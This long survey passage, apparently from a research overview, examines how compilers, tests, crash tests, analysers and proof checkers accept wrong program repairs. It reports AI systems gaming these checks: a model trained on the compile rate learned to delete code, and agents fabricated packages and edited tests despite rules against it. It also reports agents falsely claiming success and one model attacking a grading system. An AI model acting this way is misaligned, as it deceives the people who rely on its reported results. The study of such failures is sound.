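| Insert `int totl;` above the line | yes | 3 | yes | yes | normally 0 |
| Change both `totl` to `x` | yes | 2 | yes | no, drops `totl` | 0 |

The compiler accepts all four programs. Inserting `int totl;` creates a second variable with no defined starting value, so the program adds `x` to that variable and leaves `total` at zero. A compiler may warn about this, but a warning doesn't stop compilation.

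DeepFix's identifier rule, read literally, rejects the correct repair, because that repair removes the misspelt name, and accepts only the declaration. DeepFix may have been less strict in practice, since Gupta and colleagues mention the rule as one example of their heuristics and trained a separate network for undeclared variables. If the rule required only the same number of identifiers, renaming the misspelt variable to `total` would pass, but so would renaming it to `x`.

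A limit of fewer than five edits accepts the correct repair and rejects the deletion, but it accepts the other two wrong repairs, since wrong edits are often small. It can also reject the correct repair. If the student had added three numbers with three such lines, renaming would take six edits and fail, while inserting `int totl;` would still take three and pass. If the faulty line were `totl++;`, deleting it would take three edits and also pass.

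Neither dataset in *Break-It-Fix-It* would apply the limit to this mistake. Python's parser doesn't check for undeclared names, so the misspelling would not count as an error on GitHub-Python. *Break-It-Fix-It* states no limit for the DeepFix programs, so all four repairs would count as successes there.

The same choice arises in real systems. In an example from *TransRepair*, a student's program reads a number into `N` but then loops up to `n`. DrRepair added a declaration, while TransRepair changed `n` to `N`.

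TRACER, another system for student programs, has a step where the choice between repairs that compile is close to arbitrary. *Compilation Error Repair* (Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes the process. TRACER first replaces the names and values in a faulty line with their types, so that the network has fewer words to learn. The network corrects this abstract line, and TRACER then puts names back in. For the line `xyz = 4`, with `xyz` undeclared and the semicolon missing, the network correctly predicts "integer variable = integer value;". But if the program has declared two integers `i` and `j`, both `i = 4;` and `j = 4;` fit the prediction and compile.

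*MACER* (Chhatbar, Ahmed and Kar, 2020), a successor from the same research group, has learned this as a standard repair. It sorts students' corrections into 1,016 types. One of the most common, with 585 examples, replaces an undeclared name with an integer variable or value. The type doesn't specify which variable or value to use, so a later step fills it in.

### How a wrong repair spreads through training

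In Break-It-Fix-It, a wrong repair that the critic accepts becomes training data for both networks. Suppose the fixer deletes the `totl` line. The shortened program compiles, so it enters *R*ₖ paired with the broken original. In step 4 the fixer trains on this pair directly and learns to delete a line with an undeclared name.

The breaker trains on the pair in reverse, so it learns to add lines that use undeclared names. In step 3 it adds such lines to good programs, the critic confirms that the results are broken, and the pairs enter *S*ₖ. Deletion is the correct repair in each new pair, because the original program never contained the added line. The fixer then trains on many valid examples of deleting such lines, although the first example was wrong, and checking the new examples one by one would not reveal a fault.

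| Repair the critic accepted | What the breaker learns to do | What its new pairs teach the fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Change `totl` to `total` | Misspell a declared name | Restore the spelling |
| Delete the line | Add a line with an undeclared name | Delete the line |
| Insert `int totl;` | Remove a declaration | Add a declaration |

GitHub-Python has about 3 million good snippets for the breaker to work on and only 23,000 broken ones available for training, so the breaker can turn a small number of accepted repairs into a much larger set of pairs.

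The wrong kind of repair becomes more common if the critic accepts it at a higher rate than the fixer's attempts overall. If a kind makes up a share *s* of the attempts and the critic accepts a fraction *a* of them, its share of the kept pairs is *sa* divided by the sum of *sa* over all kinds. Suppose a fixer attempts a genuine repair 80% of the time and a deletion 20% of the time, and that 95% of the deletions compile but only 60% of the genuine attempts do, since they have more tokens to get wrong. Deletions then make up 28% of the kept pairs. If the next fixer copies that mix and the acceptance rates stay the same, the share rises to 39% in the second round and 50% in the third.

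These numbers are invented, and real training would also make genuine repairs more likely to compile, which would slow the drift. Break-It-Fix-It ran for only two rounds and began with fixers that had learned to undo planted mistakes. On GitHub-Python, the edit limit also blocked large deletions. The drift may well have been small, but we can't tell from the published accuracies, because every repair the critic accepts counts equally.

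### When compiling is the whole reward

One experiment removed nearly all of these restraints. *CCrepairBench* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to repair C++ programs that didn't compile. The model wrote eight repairs for each program, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In Sun and colleagues' main method, a larger language model classifies each repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. A genuine fix earns half a point, plus another half if it compiles, and any other repair earns nothing. To find out what the judge contributed, they trained the repair model again with the judge's part of the reward set to zero, so the reward depended only on whether the repair compiled.

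| Training | Repairs that compile | Repairs judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Reward only if the judge calls the fix genuine | 81.9% | 70.8% |

With the compiler as its only judge, the model learned to delete code. Trivial deletions accounted for 96% of its successful compilations. The share of programs it genuinely repaired fell from about half before this training to almost none afterwards, but its compile rate rose by 33 points, so the training would have looked very successful by that measure alone.

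The judge is far from perfect. On 100 sampled repairs, its agreement with human experts was 0.602, compared with 0.592 among the experts themselves and 0.25 for random guessing. But errors on that scale can't plausibly explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%, and a deleted line is relatively easy to recognise. The 70.8% in the last row is less secure because the same judge supplied both the reward and the measurement. Sun and colleagues also tried giving the judge's verdict a small weight of 0.1. This left the model worse on both measures (33.5% and 27.6%) than before training, and they don't explain why.

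Break-It-Fix-It also trained on a critic's verdicts but reported no such collapse. The most likely reason is that its fixer learned to imitate pairs of broken and fixed code that had passed a filter, starting with small corrections, whereas reinforcement learning pushed the model directly towards whatever compiled most often. Sun and colleagues also set no limit on the size of an edit.

### Measuring more than compilation

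Ahmed and colleagues objected to the compile rate as a measure in 2018, because deleting the faulty line removes the error in a non-trivial fraction of programs and teaches the student nothing. So they also compared TRACER's repairs with the students' own fixes. On 4,578 programs with a mistake in one line, TRACER produced code that compiled for 79.27%. They report that it recommended exactly the student's fix in 68% of cases.

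The 68% seems to be the share of cases in which any of the network's top five suggestions matched (68.32%). The top suggestion alone matched in 59.6% of cases. Both figures are for matches between abstract lines, which have types in place of names, so `i = 4;` and `j = 4;` count as the same fix, and some matches may have the wrong variable.

A repair can be correct without matching the reference fix, which Ahmed and colleagues defined as the student's next saved version that compiled. One student corrected `i!(==)j` to `!(j==i)`, while TRACER suggested the equivalent `i!=(j)`. Some reference fixes were also wrong. Another student changed a faulty print statement to `printf(c)`, which compiles with a warning and would probably fail when run, so TRACER's correct suggestion, `printf("%d",c)`, counted as a miss. The 11-point gap between compiling and matching is therefore not an estimate of how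 many repairs were wrong.

TransRepair has a wider gap on programs from the same course. It produced compiling code for 82.81% of them, but its first suggestion matched the student's line exactly in only 49.65%, even when the faulty line was known. This comparison uses the actual names, so it is stricter than TRACER's. Li and colleagues concede that a system can raise its compile rate by removing lines, and say they avoided deleting whole lines for this reason.

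Some recent work with language models still checks only whether a repair compiles. In *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model*, Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to repair formal models from which a tool generates control software. GPT-4.1 took 77 seconds per formal model on average, compared with 268 seconds for people, and both were finished once the formal model compiled. They warn that GPT-4.1 may remove entire blocks of logic to get rid of an error, so their reported success rates may be too high.

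*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that letting language models compile their programs and correct the errors raised compile rates by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, but did not make the programs more similar to the reference solutions. Similarity is only a rough guide to correctness, and the experiment didn't test what the programs did. The models with a compiler also had five attempts, while the others had one.

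*CrypFormBench* (2026), a benchmark on formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, tests the two problems separately. One task gives a model a description that fails to compile, and the other gives it one that compiles but violates properties it should satisfy. Most models did well on the first task once their output was in a form the tools could analyse, but much worse on the second.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *ComBench*. They collected 200 real build failures and the developers' fixes from four large C and C++ projects, including OpenSSL and Bitcoin. They tested 12 language models, judged by hand whether each repair that compiled also kept the developers' intended meaning, and counted how many repairs fell entirely within the developers' own changes.

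| Model | Compiles, of 200 | Correct in meaning | Matches the developers' fix | Share of compiling repairs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 146 | 82 | 40 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 73 | 48 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 | 68 | 41 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent | 131 | 84 | 52 | 64% |

GPT-5's repairs compiled in 73% of cases and were correct in 41%. Only half of the correct repairs matched the developers' fix, so exact matching would have missed the other half.

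One failure closely resembles the `totl` example. OpenSSL's code used an undeclared error constant next to a comment explaining that the other party's key was probably weak. GPT-5 replaced the constant with a nearby one that means "internal error". The code compiled, but the program would now send the other party a misleading alert. The developers had instead rewritten the error handling to send an alert about a bad key.

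Some verdicts are more debatable. In a Bitcoin example, GPT-5 included the standard library's version of a component instead of the project's own. The tested build succeeded, but Li and colleagues count the fix as wrong because it breaks the project's conventions and could stop other parts from compiling.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones now exist, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The choice of measure still affects which system appears best. GPT-5 produced 15 more repairs that compiled than Claude Sonnet 4 running as an agent, but the agent produced two more correct repairs, even though it had to find each fault itself and GPT-5 was given the relevant files.

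## Do builds, crash tests, static analysers and proof checkers fail in the same way?

Automatic checks other than compilers and test suites can also decide whether a repair has worked. An agent that installs a program's dependencies usually stops when the program builds or its tests run. A security patch has to stop a crash, and other repair tools stop when an analyser's warning disappears or a proof checker accepts a proof. All of these checks can accept wrong repairs, but for different reasons. Some cover very little of the program's behaviour, while others cover much more but follow instructions in files that the repairer can edit.

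### Set-up checks and invented packages

A program usually can't run until someone installs the packages it depends on. Language-model agents now install them, and often treat passing tests as proof that the set-up is right, although the tests only show that the program found something usable under each name it imported. The easiest wrong repair is a stub, a small fake package with the right name and just enough code to pass the tests.

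*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) measures how often agents fake a working setup. It uses four small Python projects, each built to need a package that the agent has no legitimate way to get, for example because the package is on a private server and the agent has no password. If the tests pass, the agent must have invented the package or changed the tests.

Matter ran agents in two published set-up systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. Repo2Run's own check loads the test files and lists the tests in them but doesn't run any. SetupX has other language models look for problems in the finished set-up. Both systems still recorded most of the fabricated set-ups as successes.

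The same thing happened in a real project that Matter had modified. Its tests compared a signature with a value derived from a secret key, and the key was missing. The SetupX agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

An explicit prohibition helped only a little. Matter added two sentences to SetupX's instructions, forbidding the agent to write its own version of a missing package and telling it to report failure instead. With the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Even this effect is uncertain, because the agent fabricated the package in all 12 runs of another experiment that kept the rule and also showed it the project's contributor guide at the start. Some agents quoted the rule and then broke it. One described its fake package as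 "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler agent and tried stronger measures on two models, using two of the impossible projects.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated runs of 16 | GPT-5.6 Luna, fabricated runs of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and tool | 16 | 5 |
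| Policy and tool, with fake packages named as forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| Direct prohibition in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct prohibition and tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only measure. The results improved a lot once the instructions named the forbidden act. With the direct prohibition alone, Qwen fabricated the package in only three of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept trying until it ran out of steps. Both models always succeeded on a third project, which could be set up, so the measures don't seem to have made them give up on feasible work.

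The last combination in the table also worked in SetupX once the agent could take every action, including reporting, through a proper tool call. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed the tests after that change. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a per-step reminder to pass the tests. These are small samples, but they suggest that pressure to pass a check can lead an agent to fake it despite a rule against doing so.

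### Services that recover for a few minutes

When a live service breaks, the obvious test of a repair is whether the service responds normally again. The easiest wrong repair is to restart it or empty an overfull queue, which removes the symptoms but not the cause, so the service fails again later.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *Incident-Arena*. They deployed a chat system, an online shop and a business-management program, introduced faults, and gave agents an hour to fix each one while simulated users kept sending traffic. They collected 3,000 runs using 20 tasks and ten models.

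A run had to pass two checks. First, response times and error rates had to stay within normal limits for three minutes after the agent finished. Second, the verifier restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, then checked that the repair was still in place. It also checked that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to and had left protected data intact.

The service passed the recovery check in 2,129 runs (71%), but only 1,139 runs (38%) passed both checks, so nearly half of the apparent recoveries failed the second. Some agents had made lasting changes that the task didn't permit, so not all of these recoveries were temporary. Fu and colleagues count 782 failed runs in which the repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger. That is about two fifths of all failures, which they total as 1,948 in one place and 1,861 in another. The second check doesn't seem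 unreasonably strict, because a scripted reference fix passed it on every task.

A temporary recovery can also mislead an agent that is trying to be honest. In a side experiment, an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported success because its test write happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

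### Crash tests for security bugs

Fuzzing finds many security bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. A crash test runs the patched program on that input and checks that it doesn't crash. The test covers one input and usually ignores the output. The simplest wrong repair makes the program stop early by adding a condition just before the line that crashed. Deleting the feature that contains the line also passes the test.

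*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when asked to count from the number 9.9 to the string `'0'`. The developers fixed the faulty condition, and the call now returns ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. An automatic repair system instead made the function raise an error if either value wasn't a string. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests.

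The developers had also written a new test that lists the ten expected numbers, and the automatic patch fails it. Yu, Shi and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests and ran three repair systems on them. Of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, more than 40% failed the developers' new tests. Some of these patches may be acceptable, because a developer's test can accept only one of several reasonable behaviours. That explanation is weak for the `range` patch, because it causes a call that the developers meant to support to fail.

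Meta (2025) found a much larger drop with older models. For its AutoPatchBench benchmark, it built a simple repair program that prompts a language model to rewrite one function and retries until the code builds and the crash stops. The program succeeded on about 60% of 113 bugs. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the developers' fixed version. Only 5% to 11% of the bugs still had an acceptable patch.

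Even those figures may be too high. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, all from one model, and judged five correct. The automatic comparison accepted those five and another seven. Meta also noticed that some patches changed or removed code just to avoid the crash, and that this happened more often when the model retried within the same conversation.

Current agents do better, but there is still a gap between stopping a crash and passing stricter checks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 bugs from 32 C and C++ projects. On average, 83.1% of their patches stopped the original crash. The benchmark also checked patches against other inputs that trigger the same bug, the project's own tests, and harmless inputs on which the program had to behave like a version with a carefully checked reference patch. Only 45.3% of the bugs had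 a patch that passed every check.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 97.2% to 59.2% when its patches had to pass further checks as well as stop the known crash. Of the 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed those checks, 41 only added a condition near the crash, which didn't cover other inputs that trigger the same bug. Another system, Buttercup, prevented an overflow in a network-analysis library by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

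Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, so the drop is probably larger than for ordinary bugs. However, they also checked patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed everything still left the cause partly unfixed.

Wrong patches also differ in how much harm they do. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of 51 patches that its repair system generated and that passed a crash test. A third broke intended functionality, another third blocked the reported memory error but left other problems that the developers had fixed, and the rest were equivalent to the developers' repair. A patch that only blocks the reported error may be a useful stopgap if nobody mistakes it for a complete fix.

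| Study | How it re-checked patches | Share of initially accepted patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fuzzing and comparison of internal state | 91% |
| Yu, Shi and colleagues | The developers' new tests | over 40% |
| Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | More crashing inputs, harmless inputs and project tests | 45% |
| *CodeMechanic* | Manual audit for broken functionality | 33% |

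The bugs, repair systems and standards all differ, so the table can't show whether crash-tested patches have become more reliable over time.

### Warnings that go away

A static analyser examines source code without running it and reports anything that matches its rules. For example, it may trace data from an untrusted source, such as an uploaded file, to a dangerous operation. It can check paths that no test takes, but a clean report only means that none of its rules matched. The easiest wrong repair is to delete the flagged code. Many analysers also let a comment suppress warnings on a line, such as `# type: ignore` in Python, so a repairer can remove a warning without changing what the program does.

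A clean report can be misleading even without suppression. One benchmark for set-up agents uses an analyser called pyright to look for missing imports. Matter cites a comparison from SetupX in which 90% of projects passed this check but only 38% passed when the program tried to import its packages. This gap can arise without cheating, since an analyser can find a package's files even if loading them fails, perhaps because a system library is missing.

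Security repair has a similar problem, because an analyser's warning describes a suspicious path through the code without proving that an attack is possible. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) started from descriptions of such paths for 101 known vulnerabilities. One agent wrote a working attack, a second patched the program to block it, and the first then looked for a different attack on the same weakness. In 41% of runs, it found one after the patch had blocked the original. This shows that a patch can address the reported path and leave the weakness open. The figure doesn't measure how often repair systems delete or suppress flagged code, because the study judged patches by running attacks.

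One of their examples is a fix that human developers wrote. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder, and a file named `../escape.txt` could end up outside it. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, this blocks `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but allows `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which starts with the same characters but is in a different folder. An analyser that accepts any such comparison as a safeguard would stop warning. The developers corrected the check in 2025, so the reference patch was incomplete for more than nine years.

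### Proofs of too little

A proof checker can establish that a program meets a written specification on every permitted input. The specification normally has preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the result. Such a proof rules out the hard-coded answers that can pass a small test suite, provided the specification requires the right behaviour.

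A postcondition for the earlier example `larger(a, b)` might require the result to be at least *a* and at least *b*. The correct function satisfies this, but so does one that returns |*a*| + |*b*|, which gives 8 for (5, 3). To exclude it, the specification must also require the result to equal *a* or *b*.

Specifications with this kind of gap are common in research collections. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It calls a specification weak if it allows two different results for the same input. To prove that one is weak, it produces a second program that also passes the proof checker, and an input on which the two programs give different answers. Of 3,910 verified methods in two collections, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications.

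One method is supposed to calculate how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too high. The collection had labelled its specification as strong, but the postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes the proof checker, even for a ladder that needs 462 more rungs.

A weak specification isn't always a mistake, so the 85% is not an error rate. A search function, for example, may reasonably return any position where an item occurs. But real verified systems have had harmful gaps. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. The altered program still passed the proof checker because the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once.

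A repairer that can edit the specification can create a gap in it by weakening a postcondition until it is always true, or by adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. It can also leave the specification alone and insert an assumption, which the proof checker accepts without proof. *ExVerus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing proofs about Rust programs, inspected a collection of automatically generated tasks and found many with trivially true conditions. It filtered the tasks by the majority verdict of five language-model judgements on each, which left 67.

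Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built protection against such edits into training. Their models receive a fixed specification and have to write both the program and its proof. An audit compares the returned specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. The score for a submission is

score = Ω − *A* − 3*P* + 2*V*

Here Ω is a weighted share, from 0 to 1, of the separate facts the proof needs to establish. *A* is 1 if the model altered the specification, *P* is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and *V* is 1 if the whole program passes both the proof checker and the audit. An honest complete proof scores at least 2, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. Altering the specification gives at most 0, and adding an assumption gives at most −2, so neither shortcut scores higher than an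 honest proof.

After training, the largest model wrote programs that passed both the proof checker and the audit for 93.5% of held-out tasks in one collection, up from 66.1%. But the audit only checks that the specification is unchanged, so it would have accepted the program that returns 0 if given the ladder specification.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues asked their agent to fix real Python projects and also to prove the required behaviour in a separate, smaller program. After training, 88.1% of the proofs passed, but only 72.5% of the project patches passed hidden tests. Because each proof is about the smaller program, it can be sound without establishing anything about the code that users will run.

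### Coverage and control

| Check | Behaviour it covers | How a repairer might change the check |
|---|---|---|
| Build or set-up | The imports and tests that ran | Fake a package or edit a test |
| Service recovery | Real or simulated traffic for a short period | Turn away traffic or change a monitored setting |
| Crash test | One known input | Usually no way, if the input and the test program are protected |
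| Static analyser | Many paths, for the patterns in its rules | Add a suppression comment or edit the settings |
| Proof checker | Every permitted input, for the stated property | Weaken the specification or add an assumption |

The checks that cover the most inputs are also easy to change by editing the source code, because proof checkers read specifications and assumptions from it and many analysers read suppression comments. A crash test covers far fewer inputs, but its input can be kept in a separate file that the repairer can't edit.

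The checks therefore need different remedies. A crash test needs more inputs and a way to judge the output, and locking its files would not have caught the bad `range` patch. For a proof checker, freezing the specification and banning new assumptions closes the easiest shortcuts, but somebody still has to check that the specification describes the intended behaviour. Set-up checks have both weaknesses. They cover little behaviour, and the agent must be able to install packages, which also lets it install a fake one.

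Keeping the check on a separate machine helps only if that machine is secure. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues left out some of the instructions for submitting a repair. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading system instead of completing the task, and ran its own code there.

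## Why can more search produce a larger share of wrong patches?

All the checks described so far accept some wrong patches. How many reach the user depends partly on how long the repair system keeps trying. Each new attempt might produce a correct patch or a wrong one that passes the checks, and on the hardest bugs the wrong ones usually come first.

### The first patch to pass

Suppose a language model writes one candidate patch after another for the same bug, and the system accepts the first that passes the tests. Each candidate has a probability *p* of being correct and passing, and a probability *q* of being wrong and passing. The rest fail. To accept a correct patch on draw *k*, the system needs *k* − 1 failures and then a correct patch that passes, which has probability (1 − *p* − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹*p*. Adding this up over a budget of *N* draws gives

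P(system accepts a correct patch) = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the system accepts a patch. The precision, which is the probability that an accepted patch is correct, is therefore *p*/(*p* + *q*) and doesn't depend on the budget *N*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula and shows that it also holds if the system draws all *N* candidates and picks one at random from those that pass.

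The derivation assumes that, for a given bug, the draws are independent and *p* and *q* stay the same. These assumptions fit a fixed model that gets the same prompt every time, but not GenProg, which built new candidates from earlier ones, or an agent that reads a failed test and revises its patch.

### An easy bug and a hard one

So for a single bug, a bigger budget doesn't make an accepted patch less reliable. The problem appears when the system works on a mixture of bugs. If *q* = 0.02 for both an easy bug with *p* = 0.20 and a hard bug with *p* = 0.001, the precision is 0.20/0.22, or 91%, for the easy bug and 0.001/0.021, or 5%, for the hard one.

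With one draw each, the system accepts 0.22 + 0.021 = 0.241 patches on average, of which 0.201, or 83%, are correct. With up to 100 draws each, it is almost certain to accept a patch for the easy bug, and it accepts one for the hard bug with probability 1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰, or 0.88. It then accepts 1.88 patches on average, of which 0.909 + 0.88 × 0.048 = 0.951, or 51%, are correct.

For 100 bugs of each kind, the averages are:

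| Draws allowed per bug | Easy bugs patched | Hard bugs patched | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 2.1 | 20.1 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 91.7 | 19.1 | 84.2 | 26.5 | 76% |
| 100 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 51% |

Going from 10 draws to 100 adds about 11 correct patches and 66 wrong ones. By the tenth draw, the system has patched nearly all the easy bugs, so almost all the patches it adds after that are for hard ones.

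The number of draws a patch took is therefore evidence about whether it is correct. In this mixture, a patch accepted on the first draw is correct 83% of the time, and one accepted on the twentieth only 15% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, and rejected 28% of them on problems where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight.

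### Resampling with imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem in language models. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise. Models wrote at least 50 solutions per exercise, and usually 200 or more for HumanEval. The researchers accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites for the same exercises to check which of those were correct.

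Weaker models had lower precision, which limits what they can gain by trying again. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted solutions, the weak model can't catch up, even with unlimited attempts. Several models in the study couldn't catch up to GPT-4o for this reason. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, since each draw is independent of the last, but the explanation is the one in the table. Most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of the exercises as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests catch three quarters of the wrong solutions. The formula then gives a precision of 96% on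 easy exercises and 37% on hard ones. With one attempt at each exercise, 84% of the accepted solutions are correct, and with unlimited attempts 72% are.

This fall is milder than in the two-bug example, and the model solves more exercises, 72% instead of 56%. But it also gives a wrong solution to 28% of them, up from 11%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct solution and deducted points for a wrong one. When they deducted four points, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though making more attempts carried no penalty in itself. When the deduction was large enough, the best budget was zero. In the two-bug table, if each wrong patch cancels out one correct patch, 10 draws give a net gain of about 58 correct patches and 100 draws only about two.

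The rise was much more gradual for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the study doesn't explain why. The exercises are also far smaller than most real repairs, and people wrote the tests.

### Later tests of the limit

Iyengar confirmed that tasks differ enough in difficulty to matter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but they actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Software tasks also vary in difficulty. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, and 26 of them remain unresolved by all 175 systems submitted to it.

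Another of Iyengar's results seems to contradict the 2024 study but measures something different, although Iyengar presents it as a replication. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These are shares of each model's wrong solutions, whereas Stroebl and colleagues studied the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If it solves 90% of tasks and 31% of its mistakes pass, about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a weak model solves 10% of tasks and 1.5% of its mistakes pass, about 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong.

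*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for trying again. It compares eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Among the candidates that passed the visible tests, the system chooses the one to which the small model assigned the highest average probability.

| Benchmark | Small model, eight attempts | Large model, one attempt |
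|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

This is consistent with the limit, which applies only when the large model's accuracy exceeds the small model's precision. An even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, trailed the large one on two of the four benchmarks after eight attempts. The percentages are also shares of all tasks, so they count the correct solutions that extra attempts add but don't show how many wrong ones the tests accepted.

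For whole software projects, the closest evidence comes from revising patches rather than drawing them independently. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) found that 22% of the patches that passed a generated test on the first try were wrong. Of the 22 patches that passed only after up to 15 rounds of revision, 14 (64%) were wrong.

### A larger space of patches

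A repair system can also search more widely by allowing more kinds of edit in more places, which changes both *p* and *q*. Long and Rinard measured the effect on their own systems, SPR and Prophet, which search the same patches in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet starts with the patches that most resemble successful human fixes.

Long and Rinard used 69 of the 105 bugs from the GenProg study, leaving out the 36 deliberate changes. The normal search space covers the 200 most suspicious statements. They built 16 spaces by varying this number from 100 to 2,000 and by allowing more complicated conditions and replacement expressions. The normal space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and the largest for 24. They then ran both systems on those 24 bugs in every space, allowing 12 hours for each run.

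| Result for the 24 bugs | Prophet, normal space | Prophet, largest space | SPR, normal space | SPR, largest space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 7 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| No passing patch in 12 hours | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The largest space had correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet found correct patches for nine fewer. The share of its accepted patches that were correct fell from 68% to 35%, while SPR's fell from 52% to 44%. These shares overstate how often accepted patches are correct, because they cover only the 24 bugs that have a correct patch in any of the spaces. For the other 45, any patch that passed would have been wrong.

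Part of the loss came from wrong patches that passed the tests before the system reached the correct one. Among bugs whose correct patch was available, this happened to Prophet on four in the normal space and 11 in the largest. The rest came from the time the search took. The largest space had at least 12 times as many patch templates, and a wrong patch that passes is especially slow to check because the system has to run every test on it, whereas it can drop a failing patch at the first failure.

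Whether blocked patches or timeouts mattered more depended on the tests. The PHP interpreter has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the set. On the PHP bugs, Prophet's blocked correct patches rose from three to four, while timed-out runs rose from zero to five. On the other programs, blocked correct patches rose from one to seven and timed-out runs stayed at two. A stronger test suite therefore prevented most of the extra blocking, but the search was still too slow to avoid timeouts.

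### Training changes the odds

Drawing more candidates from a fixed model doesn't change *p* and *q* for each bug, but training does, for better or worse. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on hard programming-contest problems, using checks of different strengths. For each problem, its method has the model invent related practice problems, runs a reference program to get their answers, and trains the model on them. It never uses the check for the original problem.

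The training method did better than the alternatives at every check strength, and its advantage was largest with the weakest checks. When the check accepted everything, and so couldn't help choose among samples, training raised the average share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. It didn't help on problems that the original model almost never solved.

The practice problems had reliable answers, but training on the results of a weak check can move *p* and *q* the other way. This happened when Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for producing code that compiled, and its genuine repairs almost disappeared.

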